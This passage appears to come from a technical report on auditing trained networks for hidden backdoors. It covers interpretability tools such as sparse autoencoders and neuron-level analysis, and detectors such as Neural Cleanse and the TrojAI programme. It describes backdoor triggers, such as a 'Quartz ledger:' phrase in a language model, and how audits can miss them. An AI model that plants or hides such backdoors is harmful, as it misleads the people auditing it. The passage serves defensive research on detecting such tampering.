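A bank that receives only the finished weights of its loan model could still vet the model if someone could interpret the weights. The theorems do not settle whether anyone can, because most of them concern specially constructed backdoors, not how an ordinary trained network stores what it has learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study that question by breaking trained networks into parts and trying to explain them.

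### Why one neuron may respond to several unrelated things

To interpret a single neuron, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common, which is not always obvious. In the image classifier InceptionV1, one neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to unrelated features like this are called polysemantic, and an auditor who sees one active cannot tell which feature triggered it.

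The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. Each feature has a direction, a fixed list of numbers that the network adds to a layer's activations when the feature is present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), shows how three features can share a layer of two neurons. Only two directions can be perpendicular in such a layer, but three fit if they point 120 degrees apart. For example, French could have the direction (1, 0), dogs (−0.5, 0.87) and law (−0.5, −0.87). A feature can be read back by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the products, and replacing a negative total with zero.

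| Features present | Activations | Totals for French, dogs, law | After replacing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Dogs | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| French and dogs | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that occurs alone is recovered exactly. When two occur together, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel out and the layer looks as if none were present. But if each feature independently occurs in 1 input in 100, two or more coincide in only about 3 inputs in 10,000, so the scheme rarely fails. Neither neuron corresponds to a single feature. The first is positive for French and negative for both dogs and law.

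Larger layers have room for far more features. Among 10,000 random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, a typical pair is within about two degrees of perpendicular. If each direction represents a feature, 20 other features active at full strength produce interference of roughly 0.14, compared with a true signal of 1. With 500 active, the interference reaches about 0.7, so superposition works only when few features are active at once.

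Shi and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Two features could have perpendicular directions that run diagonally across two neurons. Both neurons would then respond to both features, but the features would not interfere with each other. Turning the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own neuron.

Where directions overlap, the connections between features also become hard to read. A researcher can combine the weights between two directions into a single number that measures how strongly one feature influences the other. Under superposition, that number also includes interference from every other feature that overlaps with either of them. Shi and colleagues describe a small language model in which, for one feature, the real connections and the interference overlapped in size. In a toy model that reproduced this overlap, no size cut-off could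 separate the two.

### How a sparse autoencoder looks for features

If superposition is the right account, an auditor needs the feature directions, which nobody knows in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that estimates them from activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The procedure is as follows:

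1. Run the language model on a large body of text, here 500 million tokens, and record the activations $x$ at one layer. In Gemma-2-2B this gives 2,304 numbers for each token.
2. An encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list $z$, here 73,728 numbers, nearly all of them zero: $z = f(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}})$.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the activations from that list: $\hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}z + b^{\text{dec}}$. Each column of $W^{\text{dec}}$ is the estimated direction of one feature, and together the columns form a dictionary.
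4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\right]$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, averaged over tokens. The second is the sum of the sizes of the entries in $z$, weighted by $\lambda$. Some designs drop the second term and limit the number of non-zero entries instead.

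The two-neuron layer shows why this loss can favour the true directions. When only dogs are present, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary that contains the dog direction rebuilds them with a single entry of 1. A dictionary with directions along the neurons' axes needs entries of 0.5 and 0.87, which add up to 1.37. Both rebuild the activations exactly, so the first has the lower loss because its penalty is smaller. The penalty also distorts the result slightly. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best value for the dog entry is 0.95 instead of 1, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error.

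Researchers then label the entries, usually by showing another language model the passages where an entry is largest and asking for a description. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, showed that the method works on a commercial model by extracting up to 34 million features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet.

### What the dictionaries find and what they miss

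Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an autoencoder's dictionary against. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs reproduced about 67 percent of the variation in the activations, which would normally be considered a reasonable result, but one of them had found only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9 percent of them.

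When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs reproduced about 71 percent of the variation. Three of them found 7 to 9 percent of the directions and TopK found 43 percent, nearly all of them belonging to the most common features. This is discouraging for an auditor looking for a trigger. The rarest features in the experiment occurred about once in 300,000 samples, but a trigger phrase might never occur in the text that the auditor runs through the model. Nothing in training would then lead the autoencoder to learn a direction for it. Features that always occur together pose another problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, notes that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two such features.

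Larger dictionaries reproduce more of a real model's activations, but perhaps never all of them. Shi and colleagues report a curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to one layer of Gemma 2 9B. For a dictionary with $\hat{d}$ entries, the unexplained share of the variation is

$$0.186 + 2.708\,\hat{d}^{-0.317}$$

A dictionary with a million entries leaves about 22 percent unexplained. If this curve holds beyond the sizes anyone has measured, no dictionary will leave less than 18.6 percent unexplained.

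The share of variation a dictionary explains is also a poor guide to how much of the behaviour it captures. Shi and colleagues describe a dictionary that had 593 entries for the direction along which the activations varied most, although changing that direction had no effect on the output after the first position in the text. Small errors can matter too. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that passing one layer's activations through a leading autoencoder of the time typically made a model predict text no better than one trained with less than a tenth of the computing power.

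Auditors have a better tool than dictionaries for detecting a concept they can already name. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues in which simple classifiers trained directly on the activations did better on average than classifiers trained on dictionary entries, even when labelled examples were scarce or noisy. But those classifiers need labelled examples, and *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders, recommends autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts.

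### Checking whether explanations can be trusted

An explanation can look convincing but reveal little about the network. Saliency maps, an early kind of explanation for image classifiers, highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a decision. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested them by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrawing the maps. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change greatly. Maps based on plain gradients changed, but those from a popular method called guided backpropagation stayed much the same. The guided backpropagation maps mostly traced edges in the picture, which looked sensible because edges outline the objects.

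Korznikov and colleagues applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They gave the dictionary random directions and, in one version, limited how far training could move each direction from its starting point. This version scored almost as well as a normal autoencoder on the standard tests. A language model given descriptions of the entries predicted whether a passage would activate them with 0.87 accuracy, against 0.90 for the normal version. On a test that edits single facts, such as which country Paris is in, the limited version scored 0.73 and the normal one 0.72.

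The directions in these near-random dictionaries could still change considerably during training. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but in 2,304 dimensions a direction can do that and still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any target. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the dictionary explained 58 percent of the variation instead of 85 percent, and the score for editing facts dropped to between 0.57 and 0.62. The dictionary therefore does learn something from training, but Korznikov and colleagues conclude that an auditor could not use the standard scores to establish that a dictionary had found the model's own features.

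Board games allow a stricter check, because the researcher knows the exact position at every move. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Karvonen and colleagues on a network trained on transcripts of chess games. The best dictionaries scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, compared with 0.98 for probes trained on labelled positions. At the first layer, where the network had computed little about the position, a dictionary still scored 0.52. That score fell to 0.01 when the researchers ignored pieces on their starting squares, because the dictionary had done well by predicting that pieces were where they usually are.

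Other tests use flaws that researchers introduced deliberately. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues asked people to judge defective image classifiers with the help of saliency maps. The participants failed to identify the defects from the maps and relied mainly on the classifiers' predictions. In 2022, Adebayo and other colleagues trained networks to depend on an irrelevant cue in the images and tested three types of explanation method on them. The methods were ineffective when the user did not know which cue to look for, especially if the cue was inconspicuous, like a blurred background. Some also indicated that a network relied on a cue when it did not, so an auditor using these methods could both miss real flaws and report false ones.

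### The case that neurons are readable after all

A sparse autoencoder is useful only if the original neurons are too tangled to read. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Nick Cammarata in October 2026, argues that they are mostly readable. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped find the image-model circuit that first illustrated superposition. The essay attributes the mixed neurons in InceptionV1 to design faults in its later layers and to weak tools. When Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data, the share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99–100 percent.

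The essay's estimate for language models is preliminary and comes from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron in this model can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata treats each sign as a separate "pole". Roughly 90 percent of the poles have one main function, about 7 percent have two related functions, and researchers do not yet understand 2 to 4 percent. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7 percent of the neurons in an earlier model as interpretable.

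Some of that change comes from better models and tools, and some from what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this spread to related text "recursive generalization" and does not regard it as arbitrary mixing. According to the essay, the percentage depends on how many weak activations one includes and how broadly one defines a job. The 90 percent figure is therefore better evidence that neurons rarely combine unrelated things than that a short label captures everything a neuron does.

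Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8 percent of the neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and a language model used the descriptions to predict which passages would activate each neuron. The language model was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text, but this was an easy test because most random text has nothing to do with a given neuron.

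In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, then replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description alone. This undid 73 percent of the damage that replacing those activations could undo. They found that stronger activations both matter more to the model and are easier to describe. They also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

In a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested how well the sparsity result holds across 23 open models. The reply notes that Tigges and colleagues left one block of neurons untouched, the expert that is active for every token. With that block included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under their rule. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9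 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. So even if each neuron is readable, the explanation of a single token gets longer as models grow. The reply does not test Cammarata's 90 percent estimate, which inneratom-ai plans to examine in a separate labelling study.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron contributes to the output instead of what activates it. Their approach depends on the residual stream, a list of several thousand numbers that a language model keeps for each token of text. Each block of the network adds an update to this list, and the model calculates next-token probabilities from the final version (Hugging Face, *J-Space*). A neuron adds a fixed list of numbers multiplied by its activation,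 so researchers who can interpret that fixed list know what the neuron contributes whenever it is active.

Shone and Dunlap interpreted it using the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in July in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens estimates how a small change to the residual stream would affect the chance of each word appearing, now or later in the text, averaged over many contexts. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues that supports the method. The part of a concept's activations that the J-lens could express accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of their variation. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped that part for the corresponding part of another concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped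 the rest of the activations instead.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, makes the same contribution on two unrelated topics. It promotes the word "John" when the question is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to that fact.

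The limits of the J-lens also apply to this result. The J-lens is a linear approximation, so it misses effects that small changes do not reveal. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in the text contribute very noisy estimates that corrupt the average, and they developed a version that mostly discards them. The 1 percent figure also describes outputs, whereas an auditor searching for a trigger needs to know about inputs. An auditor who knows that a neuron promotes "John" still does not know which questions activate it, and an automated description of what activates this neuron did not mention John.

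### From a readable neuron to a cleared model

An explanation of a neuron covers one part of the network. To trace a decision, researchers have to explain how a particular output came from many parts working together. To clear a model, an audit has to go much further and show that no part or combination of parts contains a harmful rule.

Researchers have partly succeeded in tracing how networks reach decisions. One method replaces the blocks of neurons with sparse substitutes and graphs how features influenced one another for a single prompt. Shi and colleagues report that in an 18-layer model, 39 percent of the influence in these graphs passed through terms that represent whatever the substitutes failed to reproduce. The graphs also don't explain the model's attention patterns, which determine how it moves information between words. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers judged that the method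 gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

If neurons are readable, substitutes such as autoencoder features may be unnecessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and that about a hundred neurons are enough to control its behaviour on one grammar task. Shi and colleagues describe earlier work in which Marks and colleagues needed roughly 1,500 neurons to explain half of a model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement.

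But even a perfect trace covers only one input. If an auditor traces the answer about Peru from the capitals model with the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, and the prompt doesn't include the trigger, they can learn exactly how the model arrives at Lima. The neurons that recognise the trigger are inactive on that input, so the trace may contain no sign of the backdoor.

Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. At the lowest, the activations contain some information about the feature. At the highest, an account of the feature predicts behaviour that the researchers did not use to build the account. Every level concerns a feature already identified, so even a claim at the highest level cannot rule out a harmful rule that nobody has found. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one of the field's original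 hopes was to anticipate harmful behaviour before it occurred in use.

Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and about 3.3 million poles (two per neuron), so the 2 to 4 percent that researchers still do not understand amounts to between 65,000 and 130,000 poles. A backdoor could also use only neurons that are readable. For example, it could use one neuron for "quartz" and another for "ledger", with the harmful rule in how later layers combine them. A list of accurate labels for individual neurons would not include that rule.

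One method is meant to account for combinations. It splits the weights into small components and marks the ones that matter for each input. Removing any combination of the other components should not affect the output. Shi and colleagues describe a test on a language model with about 67 million weights, in which roughly 7,000 components were in use. A deliberate search of 320 steps still found sets of supposedly unimportant components whose removal changed the output drastically. An explanation that is accurate for typical cases but fails under a targeted search is not enough to rule out deliberate tampering.

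Full understanding of how models work is no longer the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team, which built the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now gives more attention to research that could help with safety within 18 months. The reasons include the need to investigate recent misbehaviour and the concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. These reasons concern urgency, so the change is little evidence either way on whether full understanding is possible.

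An auditor may not need a full account of a network if a harmful rule leaves a noticeable trace in it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. Probes on backdoored models, searches for backdoors confined to a few neurons, and the interpretability tools that audit teams use also depend on harmful rules leaving such traces.

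### Using readable models instead

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use models that are readable from the start. An explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one could replace the original. If a simple explanation agrees with the network on 90 percent of cases, it is wrong about the other 10 percent, and the user does not know which ones.

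Rudin also disputes the assumption that readable models are less accurate. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. In one of Rudin's examples, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A reviewer can read all three rules in a minute and know what the model will predict for every possible defendant, which an audit for hidden rules requires.

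The readable pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues also supports Rudin's view, although somebody still had to recognise the asthma pattern in its graphs as a mistake. Her argument is strongest for data such as patient records, where each input already means something to a person. A pixel or a token means little on its own, and no readable model comes near the performance of large networks on language and vision. Rudin gives an image example, a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures. A user can see that the model matched one wing to another, but an ordinary neural network calculates the similarity, so an auditor would still have to find out which features make two parts count as similar.

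The bank could therefore take Rudin's advice. A loan application is a short table of facts, and anyone reading a short list of rules would see one that approved applications whose amounts ended in certain digits. A company that wants a model to answer customers' letters cannot avoid the problem this way, because only large neural networks can do the job.

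## Experiments on image classifiers and the TrojAI programme

An auditor who cannot read a network's rules may still be able to detect a backdoor from its effects. Researchers first tried this on image classifiers, which suit this approach. A classifier has few possible answers, so the auditor can take each one in turn and look for a small pattern that produces it. Pixel values are also nearly continuous, so the auditor can improve a pattern in small steps.

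### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse, the detector that Wang and colleagues published in 2019, finds the smallest patch that makes a classifier assign images to each class, then checks whether one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest. Making a clean classifier label every handwritten digit a seven requires changing a large part of each image, but if the classifier has a backdoor that leads to seven, a small patch in the corner is enough.

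The search adjusts a mask and a pattern. The mask $m$ gives each pixel a number from 0 (keep the original) to 1 (replace it), and the pattern $t$ supplies the replacement. For a candidate class $y$ and a set $X$ of clean images, the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\sum_{x \in X} L\big(y, f(x')\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1, \qquad x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot t$$

The first term is large when the network $f$ gives the altered images $x'$ any label other than $y$. The second is the sum of the mask's values, weighted by $\lambda$. Without this penalty, the search could cover every image with a picture of a seven. The search starts from a random mask and pattern and adjusts them as training would adjust weights, while the network's own weights stay fixed. It requires white-box access and some clean images, but no triggered ones.

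Running the search for every class gives one mask size per class. These are invented sizes for a digit classifier, in pixels out of 784:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 62 | 48 | 71 | 66 | 58 | 69 | 64 | 12 | 75 | 60 |

The median size is 63. The distances from it are 1, 15, 8, 3, 5, 6, 1, 51, 12 and 3, and their median, the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 5.5. Neural Cleanse multiplies the MAD by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve, and divides each distance by the result. For the digit seven, this anomaly index is 51/8.15, or 6.3. Neural Cleanse treats an unusually small mask with an index above 2 as suspicious, so it flags the model. The mask and pattern for the seven show the auditor roughly what the trigger looks like. The mask for the digit one is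 also fairly small, but its index is only 1.8.

Now suppose the model is clean and the mask for the seven covers 61 pixels. The median is still 63, but the MAD falls to 4, which raises the index for the one to 2.5. The method would flag this clean model because its other masks happen to be so similar in size.

An index above 2 identifies an outlier, and the chance that an outlier is a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) incorrectly describes any model with an index above 2 as more than 95 percent likely to have a backdoor. On a bell curve, about 95 percent of values lie within two standard deviations of the middle, and about 2.3 percent lie further below it. If the mask sizes of clean classes followed such a curve independently, about a fifth of clean models with ten classes would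 have at least one class below the threshold. For a traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes, the figure would be over 60 percent.

The method also fails on models with only two classes, because both masks are equally far from the median and the index is 1/1.4826, or 0.67, whatever their sizes. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, point out that the method also assumes a single target class. If the trigger turns every digit into the next one up, no class stands out. A trigger that covers the whole image conflicts with the size penalty, although Neural Cleanse still scored an AUC of 0.90 in their tests on digit classifiers with such triggers.

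Detection was much harder on classifiers of photographs. Xu and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.92 for small triggers on digit classifiers but only 0.54, close to guessing, on CIFAR-10 photograph classifiers. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2019) reported a similar gap, with 0.94 on digits and 0.59 on CIFAR-10, using its own variant of the method. That variant drops the size penalty, assumes that the auditor knows the trigger's size, and searches every pair of original and target classes separately, so it is not an exact replication. The photograph scores were probably poor because, for many clean photograph classifiers, some small patch also changes the label.

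### Stimulating neurons and learning from example models

In 2019, Yingqi Liu and colleagues introduced ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), software that feeds clean images to a network, sets one neuron at a time to a range of artificial values, and records the effect on the output. If raising one neuron's value makes the network label every image a speed-limit sign, that neuron is suspicious. The software then searches for an input pattern that activates the neuron and checks whether the pattern works as a trigger on other images.

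ABS needs the weights, control of the activations and a few clean images. It assumes that the backdoor works through one neuron, or very few, so it could miss one that spreads its effect evenly over many neurons. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on the American government research programme TrojAI, credits neuron-based methods with greater precision but notes that they are slow on networks with many neurons.

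Kolouri and colleagues avoided searching each suspect model. They trained hundreds of clean and backdoored classifiers, then used them to develop a fixed set of test images whose outputs reveal which kind a model is. If $f_n$ is an example model and $c_n$ records whether it has a backdoor, the procedure chooses test images $z_1, \dots, z_M$ and a simple classifier $h$ together, so as to minimise

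$$\sum_n L\big(h(f_n(z_1), \dots, f_n(z_M)),\, c_n\big)$$

plus a penalty that keeps the images smooth. The finished images look like coloured noise. To screen a new model, the auditor runs it on them and passes its outputs to $h$. This takes about 20 milliseconds for a traffic-sign classifier, compared with about 30 minutes for the pairwise variant of Neural Cleanse.

Ten such images gave an AUC of 1.00 on digits and on CIFAR-10, between 0.90 and 0.96 on traffic signs, and 0.92 on a larger set of photographs. The test models had different trigger patches from the example models. But a single image of random noise, used with a trained classifier in the same way, also reached 0.94 on digits. The backdoors in the digit models must have changed their behaviour so broadly that almost any input revealed them. When Kolouri and colleagues planted fainter backdoors by training on far fewer triggered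 images, detection accuracy fell to almost 60 percent with noise but stayed above 95 percent with the learned images.

Xu and colleagues used a similar design in Meta Neural Trojan Detection. The auditor trains 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored example models, with triggers of random shape, position and transparency, then uses the models' outputs to train ten queries and a small classifier. The example models can be much less accurate than the suspect model. For CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues trained them on only 2 percent of the usual data, and the resulting models labelled 39 percent of images correctly, compared with 61 percent for the models under test. The classifier's average AUC across images, speech, electricity records and film reviews was still over 0.97. On CIFAR-10, where Neural Cleanse had performed close to chance, it was 0.92 for small triggers and 0.95 for triggers blended into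 the whole image.

The example models used to train Xu and colleagues' classifier build in an assumption about the attack, although they say their method makes none. The classifier learns to distinguish clean models from the kinds of backdoored models the researchers thought to produce. When they trained it only on clean models, to flag anything unusual, its AUC was 0.64 on CIFAR-10 with small triggers and no better than guessing on film reviews.

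| Method | What it looks for | What it assumes about the trigger | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A class that needs an unusually small mask | It is small and sends images from every class to one target | Weights and clean images |
| ABS | A neuron that forces one label | It acts through one neuron or very few | Weights, control of activations and clean images |
| Universal Litmus Patterns | Telltale outputs on learned images | It has effects similar to those of the example triggers | Outputs and hundreds of example models |
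| Meta Neural Trojan Detection | Telltale outputs on learned queries | It has effects similar to those of randomly generated triggers | Outputs, a little clean data and many example models |

The last two methods need only black-box access to the suspect model, if it returns a score for each class rather than only the winning label. For text, Xu and colleagues also had to insert their queries after the step that converts words to numbers, which an ordinary user cannot do.

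### How TrojAI tested detectors

Each of those methods came with tests designed by its inventors, but TrojAI separated the two roles. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, announced the programme in 2019 and started it in 2020. Contracted research teams built detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests with other institutes. Outside groups could also enter through a public leaderboard. In total, the testers produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors.

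The first four rounds used classifiers that identified invented traffic signs pasted onto street photographs. Each round had at least 1,000 models, nearly all over 99 percent accurate. A trigger could be a coloured polygon on the sign or in the background, or a photo filter that changed the colours of the whole image. Some triggers worked only on one class of sign, or only in a certain position or colour, and a model could contain up to four triggers. Later rounds covered text, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detectors and finally language models with up to nine billion weights.

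For each round, the testers published a training set of models labelled clean or backdoored and withheld two other sets. The teams submitted their detectors as software packages, which NIST ran on its own offline machines. Each detector received a complete model, usually with a few clean examples, and returned the probability that the model had a backdoor. The teams never saw the withheld models, so they could not guess a trigger from a model's outputs.

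At first the programme scored detectors by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. A detector that always answers 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 per model. For a clean model, the loss is 2.3 if the detector reports a 90 percent chance of a backdoor and 6.9 if it reports 99.9 percent. Teams learned to avoid extreme answers and spent much of their time adjusting probabilities instead of improving detection, so the programme made AUC its main measure.

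False positives were a persistent problem. A badly trained classifier may mistake one sign for another, and almost any classifier can be fooled by some patch, even if nobody planted one. Reese and colleagues call these accidental weaknesses natural trojans. The testers tried to reduce them by training accurate models that resist deliberately misleading images. This made for a fairer test of detectors, but it also made the clean models more accurate and resistant than many that an auditor would meet elsewhere.

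### Analysing weights and reconstructing triggers

The simplest successful detectors in TrojAI examined the suspect model's weights without running the model. One team calculated summary statistics for each layer's weights, such as the largest value, the average and the spread, along with measures of the layer's overall structure, and trained an ordinary classifier on the statistics of the labelled models. Another team turned each model's weights into one long list of numbers and trained a linear classifier on these lists to separate clean models from backdoored ones. When the models came from a known base model, the team first subtracted the base model's weights.

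Using the weights directly is difficult because a layer's neurons have no natural order. Swapping two neurons, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes, so the 5,000th weight in one model may have nothing to do with the 5,000th in another. Sorting each layer's weights by size removes the dependence on order. On models from a separate 2022 contest that all started from random weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic-sign classifiers. Sorting made results worse on fine-tuned models, whose neurons keep the base model's order, and lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for one design.

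A third approach, which in its basic form needs no labelled models, adds up the final-layer weights for each class and applies a standard test for a single outlier. If a trigger sends every image to one class, the last layer has to map a very wide range of features to that class, so the weights leading to it tend to be unusually large. Like Neural Cleanse, this method looks for one odd class, but it computes a sum for each class instead of running an optimisation.

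Trigger inversion was slower, and much of the teams' work went into making it practical. K-Arm, for example, keeps switching its search to whichever class looks most promising, instead of finishing one class at a time. It judges this by how small the class's trigger is and how fast it is shrinking, and makes some random choices so that it does not drop the right class too early. In one model, the true target class still had a larger trigger than many others after several rounds of searching, so a detector that picked the class with the smallest trigger at that point would have missed it. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62 to 99 percent compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS.

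A method called Ex-Ray deals with natural trojans by comparing the features that a suspected trigger adds with the features that normally distinguish the two classes. If a patch makes a classifier label cats as dogs by adding something like a dog's muzzle, Ex-Ray treats the patch as a natural trojan. Adding this check to ABS improved accuracy by 17 to 41 percent.

Searching for a trigger is much harder in object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each thing in a picture, because a trigger may affect any box. Existing methods, including Neural Cleanse and ABS, took about 50 hours per model, but the programme allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, a method from the team behind K-Arm, drops unpromising boxes and classes early and finishes in a few hundred seconds. It was right on 94 percent of 594 models from two rounds, compared with 61 percent for methods adapted from image classification.

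ODSCAN also shows that planted and natural triggers can be hard to tell apart. Natural triggers in clean object detectors often work on more than half of all images. Some planted backdoors respond only to their exact trigger, so the approximate version that ODSCAN recovers may work on only 50 to 70 percent. Because success rate alone cannot separate the two, ODSCAN also uses the model's confidence in each altered box.

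The table gives AUCs from Reese and colleagues for six rounds. Where they list several versions of the linear classifier, the table shows the best one. The file size is the round's total divided by its number of models.

| Round and task | Average file size | Linear classifier on weights | Weight statistics | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 149 MB | 0.96 | not given | 0.96 |
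| 11, image classification | 145 MB | 0.99 | not given | 0.96 |
| 13, object detection | 295 MB | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14, game playing | 0.3 MB | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 572 MB | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 16, game playing | 69 MB | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Opacity did not prevent detection, at least for these backdoors. In every round, at least one detector separated most backdoored models from clean ones, although none of the detectors explained how a network worked. This weakens premise 1 of the safety argument.

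### Detectors that fitted one round too closely

Rounds 10 and 13 both used object detectors built from public pretrained models, yet the linear classifier's score fell from 0.96 in round 10 to near chance in round 13. The difference was in how varied the models were. Round 10 had two network designs and a single set of images, which Reese and colleagues say favoured backdoor detectors trained on example models. Round 13 had more designs and several sets of images. A classifier trained on weights can learn what a backdoor looks like in one narrow family of models, but that knowledge may be useless for another. ODSCAN, which searches each model afresh, scored 0.95 in round 10 and 0.93 in round 13.

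The testers expected some overfitting and designed the rounds to reveal it. A team could submit a new version of its detector about every 12 hours and see its score on the hidden test set. By keeping the changes that raised the score, a team could gradually fit its detector to that set without ever seeing the models. The testers used the second hidden set, on which teams got no such regular feedback, to measure how much of a score came from this fitting.

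The programme also reduced the training sets over time, in some rounds to one clean model and one backdoored model, to push teams towards methods that do not need many examples. These conditions are closer to an auditor's, since someone who downloads one large model cannot train thousands of similar ones for comparison, as Meta Neural Trojan Detection requires.

Some detectors did transfer. In round 14, agents moved through a simple game world that contained lava, and one team measured how strongly each part of the scene pushed an agent towards or away from each move. Clean agents showed a clear aversion to moves that led into lava, but the team's example of a backdoored agent showed none. A detector built on these measurements reached an AUC of 0.99 in round 14 and, without adjustment, 0.98 in round 16, where the game world varied. It transferred because it relied on an effect of the backdoor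 that did not depend on the trigger's appearance. However, Reese and colleagues found that every technique needed substantial rework to transfer between fields as different as images and text.

### Whether larger networks are harder to screen

Larger networks might be harder to screen for backdoors because they have more places for one. Reese and colleagues found that, with the same data and type of trigger, detection accuracy using weight statistics fell as the models grew. Their explanation is that many tiny changes can add up to a strong effect in a large network, while a small network needs bigger changes, which are easier to detect.

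They advise caution about this result because a larger model also produces more statistics, so the classifier needs more example models to learn which statistics matter. The comparison also involved different network designs, some of which may reveal backdoors more clearly. Nor do the results by round vary consistently with model size. The question-answering models in round 15 were about twice as large as the object detectors in round 13, but both weight-based methods did far better on the question-answering models.

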